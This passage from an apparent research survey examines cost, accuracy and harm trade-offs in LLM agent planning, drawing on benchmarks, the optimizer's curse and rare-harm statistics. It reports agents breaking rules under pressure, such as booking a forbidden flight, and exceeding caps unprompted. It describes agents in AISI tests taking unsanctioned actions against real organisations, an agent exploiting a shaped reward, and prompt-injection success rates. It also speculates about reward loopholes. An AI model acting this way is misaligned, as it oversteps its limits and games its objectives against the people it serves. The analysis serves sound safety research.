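Mukherjee and Tanjim compared this joint search with a two-stage search. In most of their descriptions, the first stage looks for an accurate and safe harness, and the second reduces its token use without losing more than two points of accuracy. They also tested the joint search with parts left out. The table gives averages over twelve language models.

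| Search | Accuracy on seven skills | Safety score | Average over ten domains | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.611 | 572 |
| Two stages | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.584 | 667 |
| Joint, tokens free | 0.512 | 0.748 | 0.583 | 641 |
| Joint, no safety instructions | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.584 | 620 |

The joint search scored 2.7 points higher than the two-stage search and used 95 fewer tokens per example. About half of the 2.7-point gain comes from the three kinds of safety test among the ten domains. The other seven domains are skills such as coding and mathematics.

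Optimising in stages can miss better designs, as it did for database queries. The first stage chose a harness that wrote a query, checked it and tried again, and the second stage could only trim that design. The joint search found a harness that showed the model only the relevant tables and usually wrote the query once. It got 36.8% of queries right, compared with 28.0% for the staged design. The cost optimiser in the duplicate-records example was also limited to trimming an existing design.

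Penalising token use can also lower accuracy. In a task of finding names in text, the joint search dropped a thorough method that looked for one type of name at a time. Accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 69.1% when token use was not penalised.

The test sets are too small to settle whether joint search is better. Each skill had 50 test examples, written by a language model. At that size, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The paper reports much smaller errors because it counts every model's answer to the same question as a separate trial. Comparing two harnesses on the same questions removes some of the noise, but probably not enough to make a 2.7-point difference convincing.

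On seven public benchmarks that the search did not use, the joint harnesses averaged 67.6% accuracy and the two-stage harnesses 65.0%, but the two-stage harnesses did better on four of the seven. The joint harnesses' higher average comes from a single mathematics benchmark, where they scored 78.5% against 52.7%. Without that benchmark, the two-stage harnesses would be ahead by about one point.

The safety score gives equal weight to refusing unsafe requests and helping with harmless ones. For example, the model should refuse to help a user with hepatitis buy a bottle of tequila, but should help a user without such a condition. A model that always refuses scores 0.5, as does one that always helps. Against that baseline, the joint search's score of 0.781 is a moderate success, while the 0.569 of an earlier method that searched only for accuracy is barely better. Another language model grades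 the responses, and a second grading model mostly agreed with it.

None of this measures damage from tool calls. A harness could get a perfect safety score and still delete the wrong customer record while carrying out a harmless request.

### Measuring a whole set of trade-offs

MoMHa's search ranks candidates by one number, so it needs its weights in advance. A search can instead keep the Pareto front and leave the choice for later. Researchers then need a way to tell whether one front is better than another, and the usual measure is *hypervolume*. With every goal written so that more is better, it is the volume of all the results that at least one plan on the front matches or beats:

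$$\text{HV}(P;r_0)=\text{volume}\,\big\{y:\; r_0\le y\le p\;\text{ for some } p\in P\big\}$$

$P$ is the front, and $r_0$ is a reference point that marks the worst result worth counting.

With two goals, the hypervolume is an area. The earlier plans A ($0.10 and a 5% risk), B ($2.00 and 3%) and C ($3.00 and 0.2%) together cover an area of 10.7, in dollars times percentage points, when the reference point is $4.00 and 6%. Without B, the area is 8.7. B therefore increases the hypervolume, even though no weighted sum would ever select it.

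The choice of reference point can change which front has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point above, B and C together cover 8.8 and A and B together cover 7.9. If the worst risk counted is 20% instead of 6%, B and C cover 36.8 and A and B cover 62.5. A larger hypervolume also doesn't guarantee a good plan for any particular user, because the extra volume may lie in a region the user would never choose from.

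Mukherjee and Tanjim report a hypervolume of 0.481 for the joint search, 0.425 for the two-stage search and 0.362 for the method that searched only for accuracy.

### Keeping the front during the search

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) builds workflows, which are fixed arrangements of model calls and other operations, such as drafting several solutions and voting on them. It scores each workflow on accuracy, token cost, latency, robustness to rewording and consistency between runs.

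MoFlow builds a workflow one edit at a time and records the partial workflows as points in a tree. Each point stores the best trade-offs found from there, instead of a single score. On each pass, MoFlow picks random weights for the five goals and follows the most promising edits for those weights. It then runs the resulting workflow or estimates its results, and updates every point along the path. A result that is poor for the current weights may be excellent for others, so MoFlow keeps every result on the Pareto front. When a user later supplies weights, MoFlow looks up a workflow in the tree without calling a language model. On a software-engineering benchmark, one search found workflows ranging from a single repair step that used 25,000 tokens to a four-step workflow that used 194,000.

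Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other methods on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering. They ran each of the other methods separately for eleven sets of weights, but used a single MoFlow search for all eleven. MoFlow's average hypervolume was 24.02, compared with 21.66 for the best of the other methods. A version of MoFlow that reused data from earlier searches reached 24.43. The example with A, B and C shows that the choice of reference point can bias the ranking of methods, although Lu and colleagues argue that it doesn't.

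A single MoFlow search on a mathematics benchmark used 132 million tokens just to run workflows. The other methods averaged between 5.6 and 28.7 million for each set of weights, so MoFlow saves tokens only if users want at least 5 to 24 different trade-offs, depending on the method it is compared with. The version of MoFlow that reuses earlier data needs only about 3 million tokens once that data has been collected.

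MoFlow has no term for harm, and its robustness and consistency measures can't replace one. Both measure how much accuracy varies, so a workflow that fails every time gets the best possible score on them. MoFlow would also need to combine results differently to handle risk. The same edit can turn out well or badly because a language model fills in the details, and MoFlow keeps the good outcome as an available trade-off instead of averaging it with the bad one. This gives an optimistic estimate of accuracy, but for a deletion that goes wrong one time in ten, it would hide the failures.

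*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a Pareto front for each request and does include a measure of safety. It runs the agent once, then has a language model write three new sets of short instructions for planning, using tools, checking and stopping. One set aims for a better task score, one for a better-run process and one for lower risk. MOAE runs the agent with each set, keeps the runs on the Pareto front, and repeats the procedure from the best of them. After seven complete runs, it discards any that did worse than the first on the task or on safety. It then chooses the run with the best process quality, breaking ties by safety and then by task score.

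The risk score reflects whether untrusted text from a tool influenced the agent's actions or its answer. The table shows results for 180 travel-planning requests with Gemma-4-31B, an open model.

| Method | Task score | Process quality | Risk score | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 | 56,600 |
| Best of seven ordinary runs | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 | 392,200 |
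| Search by weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 | 398,700 |
| MOAE, normal choice | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 | 396,600 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 | 396,600 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 | 396,600 |

MOAE's normal choice did better on the task than the weighted sum, with nearly the same risk. Jiang and colleagues tried only one set of weights, with all three goals equal, so another set might have matched MOAE. The last two rows show the effect of choosing differently from the same seven runs. The lowest-risk runs have less than a third of the normal choice's risk but complete much less of the task.

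Keeping the front accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, MOAE's gain in task score over an ordinary run fell from 0.096 to 0.087, and its reduction in risk from 0.096 to 0.079. In a separate test on 64 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-30B, the number of successful attacks fell from six (9.4%) to zero.

MOAE can't work this way with tools that change the real world. If an agent books a flight in each of seven runs, choosing the safest run afterwards doesn't cancel the other bookings. Jiang and colleagues ran their tests in benchmark environments, where this problem doesn't arise. An operator would need test copies of the real tools, or a world model accurate enough to replace them. The operator would also need a way to score each run, because MOAE selects runs using the same measures that the table reports.

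### What the four systems cover

None of the four systems does everything that a joint planner has to do.

| System | Chooses individual tools | Charges for computation | Prices harm from actions | Plans beyond one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE-Act | No, only the kind of action | No, only for interactions | Partly, as a fixed penalty for unauthorised irreversible actions | Partly, it predicts the rest of the run but chooses one action |
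| MoMHa | No | Yes, for the finished program's tokens | No, it scores refusing and helping | Yes, it designs the whole program in advance |
| MoFlow | No, it chooses workflow operations | Yes, for tokens and latency | No | Yes, it searches over whole workflows |
| MOAE | No, it writes rules for using tools | No, it only reports tokens | Partly, it scores the influence of untrusted text | Yes, it compares complete runs |

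The systems in the table are weakest on tool choice, although it is the best-studied part of the problem. INTENT evaluates individual calls and looks several steps ahead, but does not account for tokens or harm. R2A2 covers most of the table's columns, but only in theory.

The tests in these papers have similar gaps. ToolSandbox, as Liu, Jiao and colleagues use it, comes closest to measuring success, cost and risk together, because the agent's actions have lasting effects and a critical error reduces the score to zero. But the score leaves out the price of calls and tokens. It also adds no penalty for damage when the task has already failed, since a run that reaches no milestones gets zero whether or not the agent deleted something. MoFlow's benchmarks measure computation on questions and coding problems, but not damage. MOAE's tests penalise the agent for attacks, but not for the tokens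 it uses.

A benchmark for a joint planner would need a price for each tool, a charge for tokens and a stated amount of damage for each harmful change. It would also need tasks in which a precaution helps only several steps later, as the backup does in the duplicate-records example.

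## Why the trade-off is hard to get right

A system that chose tools, accounted for computation and harm, and planned ahead could still pick bad plans. A plan's risk depends on the resources the agent puts into precautions, so a planner can't estimate cost and risk separately and then add them. The estimates also contain errors, and a search for the best total tends to select plans that these errors make look better than they are.

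### What a precaution is worth

Suppose the agent in the duplicate-records example is about to delete 200 records, and four of them are not duplicates. Rebuilding a lost record costs $60 in staff time. A $1 backup reduces that to $5 per record. A person can also check each record before the agent deletes it, which costs 50 cents of their time per record and catches every mistake.

| Precaution | Paid in advance | Repairs afterwards | Total |
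|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $240 | $240 |
| Check every record | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Backup | $1 | $20 | $21 |
| Both | $101 | $0 | $101 |

Checking a record and having a backup each change the value of the other. A check prevents $1.20 of harm on average when there is no backup, more than twice what the check costs, but only 10 cents when there is one.

A planner that gives every deletion the same risk figure, as TAS's scoring rules do, would run the checks and skip the backup. It would also skip a dry run, which lists the records a command would delete without deleting them.

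A tight budget makes the mistake more likely. If a manager cuts the agent's budget from $50 to 50 cents, the agent can't afford the backup, so the company saves $1 but pays $220 more in repairs. He et al. argued from Soteria's results that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but they do conflict when the budget is 50 cents.

### Acting on guesses

An agent can also save money by guessing instead of looking. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this saves and how many failures it adds. Their aggressive agents fill every gap in their knowledge with an assumption, plan all the way to the goal, and replan only when an action fails. Their conservative agents rely only on what they have observed, so they plan only a short way ahead, look around and plan again.

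The tests used two text-based environments with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, the agent must reach a coin in a nine-room building, knowing which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. In ALFWorld, it must move an object between rooms of a house without knowing where anything is. Some of the aggressive agents in Coin Collector also received statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

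The table shows results for Coin Collector, averaged over three language models that wrote their plans directly. Nearly every run reached the coin.

| Strategy | Model calls per problem | Failed attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4.37 | 0.04 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 3.79 | 2.80 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after failures, with statistics | 2.87 | 1.05 |

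The best strategy depends on how much a failure costs compared with a model call. Without statistics, the aggressive strategy saves about half a call but adds almost three failures, so it is cheaper only if a failure costs less than a fifth of a call. With statistics, the aggressive strategy is cheapest if a failure costs less than about 0.7 calls, the mixed strategy if it costs between 0.7 and 1.5 calls, and the conservative strategy if it costs more. A model call often costs a cent or less. If one wrong guess in a hundred destroyed a $60 record, the average failure would cost 60 cents, and caution would easily be worth the extra calls.

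In ALFWorld, the models relied on ordinary knowledge about houses instead of the statistics. For the two models with full results, the aggressive strategy made 33% to 38% fewer calls and added 1.5 to 2.5 failures per problem. But when the models wrote a formal description of the house for a separate planning program to solve, conservative agents failed more often than aggressive ones.

Failed actions also do little harm in the simulator. It rejects an impossible action and changes nothing, whereas a real database will carry out a mistaken deletion. In 20% of the aggressive planning rounds in Coin Collector, a move took the agent to a different room than it had planned. The agent almost always discovered this when a later move failed. An agent deleting records could have removed several more by then.

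Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, so the statistics were exactly right, but the models that wrote formal descriptions treated them almost as facts. If each connection holds 81% of the time, independently of the others, a route that relies on three connections works only 53% of the time. Conservative agents never received the statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if it used them to decide where to look first.

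### Whether tight budgets make agents less safe

No published study seems to have tested this question directly by giving an agent the same tasks with different budgets and counting the harm. Jiang and Tang (2026) come close in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They gave agents strict rules and put them in situations where keeping the rules made the task hard or impossible. In one case, the user urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9:00, the rules forbid air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent searched the rail routes and then booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it reported that no permitted route existed.

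The table shows the average share of rules that agents kept and the share of tasks they completed, under low and high pressure.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Completed, low pressure | Completed, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
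| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Every model followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang also conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models write more elaborate excuses. The table only weakly supports this, since GPT-4o lost 23% of its initial score and the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 24%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment also mixes scarce resources with urgency and conflicting goals, so it can't isolate the effect of a budget.

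Newer models also break limits without urgent wording. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, in simulated economic tasks. The models committed violations in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases even when nobody asked them to. In one case, every model refused a direct request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it without being asked when they had a target for returns.

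As one remedy, Jiang and Tang hid the urgency and the tool failures from the part of the agent that makes decisions. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini's rule-keeping from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 54.5% to 56.1%. The remedy is in tension with the earlier evidence from BATS and BAVT that agents plan better when the remaining budget guides their choices. A designer could perhaps have a controller track the money and tell the model only which calls it may make, but this needs testing.

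### Overrating the chosen plan

Suppose a planner compares 20 plans that each have a 2% chance of an accident. Its risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Although each estimate is right on average, the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 1.07%, because the largest underestimate averages 1.87 standard deviations.

This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler and stresses that the choice itself need not be bad. In the example, all the plans are equally safe, so the planner loses nothing by picking the one with the lowest estimate, but its estimate for that plan is too low.

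That becomes dangerous when the planner compares the estimate with a limit. If an operator allows a risk of at most 1.5%, all 20 plans are too risky. Each plan has a 16% chance of getting an estimate below the limit, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 does. A planner that minimises estimated risk will then choose such a plan.

Looking at more plans makes the curse worse. In standard deviations, the average overrating is

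$$\kappa_K=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big]$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal errors and $K$ is the number of equally good plans. It is 0.85 for three plans, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Plans usually differ in quality, which reduces how much the planner overrates the one it picks. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, and the planner finds the best option 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07. Because of a simulation error, their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the first case.

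Shared errors also reduce this overrating, since an error that affects every plan equally can't change which one is chosen. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the overrating of the plan chosen from 20 equal plans halves to about 0.93 standard deviations. But comparing the plans won't reveal a shared error. If all 20 wrongly assume that a phone number identifies a customer, every risk estimate is too low.

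*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the model used the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Sixteen simulated runs per plan would already be a lot for an agent, and a score from one trial, like those that trained SURE-Act, depends even more on luck.

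### Shrinking the estimates

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what the planner would have expected before making it. If comparable plans have an average value of $m$, and $\hat{x}$ is the estimate for one plan, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde{x}=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat{x}-m)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values across plans, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If plans hardly differ and the estimates are noisy, the fraction is close to zero and the planner gives the estimate little weight. In the example with 20 identical plans, $s$ is zero and every corrected estimate is 2%, so no plan meets the 1.5% limit.

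The correction can also change which plan wins. Suppose comparable plans have an average risk of 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A planner estimates the risk of an unfamiliar plan at 1.0%, with an error of 1 point, and the risk of a familiar plan at 1.3%, with an error of 0.25 points. The corrected estimates are 1.8% for the unfamiliar plan and 1.44% for the familiar one, so the familiar plan is the better choice. Without the correction, a planner will favour plans with less reliable risk estimates. The optimistic world models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn about, described earlier, are an example.

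Shrinking needs good values for $m$, $s$ and $e$. An operator can take these from past runs of similar jobs, but a new kind of job has no such runs. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns, for business experiments, that results are sensitive to these starting assumptions, perhaps especially after selection. If the planner wrongly assumes an average risk of 0.5%, shrinking will make dangerous plans look safer.

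Better estimates don't guarantee better results either. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinking brought the winners' average measured advantage to within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points before. But rules that used this correction to decide whether to accept a change did no better over whole runs than accepting any change that scored higher. One likely reason is that most changes after the first round made the instructions worse, so there was little to gain from choosing among them more carefully.

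A planner can also score the winning plan again with fresh simulations. Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But fresh simulations from the same world model would repeat that model's systematic errors.

### Measuring harms that rarely happen

Both remedies need some data about the harm, and for the worst harms there may be none. Suppose an agent has done no harm in $n$ independent runs. If the true chance of harm per run is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit for $p$, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

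$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without an accident, the risk of one could still be 3% per run. An operator needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. At 80 cents each, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria cost on an airline task, those runs would cost $24,000. If one accident occurs during the test, the operator needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Even if the test supports that claim, a company that uses the agent 1,000 times a day might have an accident every ten days.

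Most agent benchmarks are far smaller than this. For example, MOAE recorded no successful attacks in 64 AgentDojo cases, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 4.7%.

An operator can sometimes avoid the long test by splitting an accident into more common events and measuring how often each happens. Suppose a record is lost only if the agent matches two customers wrongly, which happens 2% of the time, and the backup fails, which happens 1% of the time. A few thousand runs are enough to measure both rates fairly well, and if the events are independent, the risk is 1 in 5,000. But if they share a cause, such as corrupt records that lead to wrong matches and also break the backup, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100.

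### A test in which harm was common

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found frequent violations in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

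The overall rate is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. They were not, because some agents left accounts and other material online that later agents used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The interval is therefore too narrow, even for predicting the result if AISI repeated the same test.

It is even weaker evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

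Anthropic's own review found a much lower rate, with three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about 1 in 47,000, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Most of the difference is probably because AISI's agents had internet access from the start, while Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed and its models reached the internet only because of a configuration error. A planner should use the rate among runs in which the harm was possible, because using 1 in 47,000 for an agent with open internet access could underestimate the risk by a factor of thousands.

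Someone also has to notice harm before it can be included in an estimate. Researchers reviewed all the runs only after AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic. Without that alert, some of the ten might have counted as clean. If a review catches only half of all harmful runs, the upper limit after $n$ apparently clean runs is $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, so the operator needs 60,000 such runs to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

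### Rewards that an agent can exploit

The optimizer's curse comes from luck, but training can produce a more persistent version, in which an agent learns where its reward differs from the designer's intention. Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a 2025 Stanford course project, gives a small example. The agent was a neural network with about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, and it solved artificial tasks with a calculator and a lookup tool.

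Srinivasan compared three rewards, all of which gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.01 per step. The cost-aware reward also subtracted 0.05 for each tool call, while the shaped reward added 0.1 for each call to a tool that suited the task and subtracted 0.05 for other calls. The last column in the table is accuracy minus 0.1 per call, which Srinivasan used to compare the rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tool calls per task | Accuracy minus cost |
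|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.7% | 1.32 | 0.865 |
| With a charge per call | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.885 |
| With a bonus for suitable calls | 98.0% | 8.09 | 0.171 |

The agent with the bonus called suitable tools repeatedly, almost until the ten-step limit. This raised its reward, since one suitable call followed by a correct answer earns 1.08, while nine followed by the same answer earn 1.80. The bonus was meant to teach the agent which tool to use, but the agent received it even when a call returned nothing new.

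A limit on the total bonus would have helped. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, the bonus for useful documents can add at most 0.25, however many searches the agent makes. A penalty per tool call can also be too high. With a penalty of 1 per call, Srinivasan's agent stopped using tools and its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

A trained agent could exploit weaknesses in other objectives. TAS gives far fewer harm points to "merge_records" than to "delete_record", so an agent trained on those points might learn to destroy records by merging them. SURE-Act's risk term counts only unauthorised actions, so an agent might learn to get one vague permission at the start and treat everything afterwards as authorised. More data wouldn't fix either problem, because the error is in what the reward measures.

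The problem with Srinivasan's agent was easy to detect because the comparison used a measure that was not part of the agent's training reward. The agent would have looked like the best of the three on the shaped reward alone. An operator could check a joint planner in a similar way, by counting the records that staff had to restore and comparing the total with the planner's risk scores.

### Charging for the planning

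Checking more plans, simulating them repeatedly and verifying the chosen plan all use tokens and time, but few objectives include them. INTENT's tool budget, for example, leaves out the extra tokens that its forecasts use.

Even studies of efficiency can miss part of the cost. Huang and colleagues measure cost mainly by the number of model calls. In Coin Collector without statistics, aggressive planners made fewer calls than conservative ones but wrote about twice as many output tokens. The token count excludes hidden reasoning, the text some models generate before their visible answer, because providers don't report it consistently. If guessing the layout of a building takes more reasoning than choosing the next door, the aggressive strategy could cost more.

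Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, separate an agent's internal budget, for its own computation, from its external budget, for its actions. They note that developers mostly measure resource use only after a run. In their tests, an agent had to predict at each step a range for the resources it still needed, and warn when it was unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, the correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. A model that is good at the task may therefore be poor at judging how much more thinking its budget allows.

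The optimizer's curse makes the trade-off harder to get right because it exaggerates the benefit of planning. Suppose the true values of possible plans have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. Evaluating a plan costs 1 cent. The table compares choosing the plan with the highest estimated value with choosing one at random.

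| Plans compared | Apparent gain | True gain | Cost of evaluation | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 cents | 7.3 cents | 4 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 8 | 20.1 cents | 10.1 cents | 8 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 16 | 25.0 cents | 12.5 cents | 16 cents | −3.5 cents |

A planner that ignored the cost of evaluating plans would keep adding more, since each one raises the expected gain a little. If it subtracted that cost but didn't correct its estimates for noise, it would stop at about eight plans, although four would be better. With 16 plans, it would estimate a profit of 9 cents but lose 3.5 cents. Shrinking the estimates first would give the right gain and stopping point, provided the noise level was known.

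Planning time can also add risk. In the earlier example of a customer record exposed on a public web page, the card numbers stay visible while the planner compares ways to remove them. A more thorough search might find a plan less likely to lose the record, but it also leaves more time for someone to copy the numbers.
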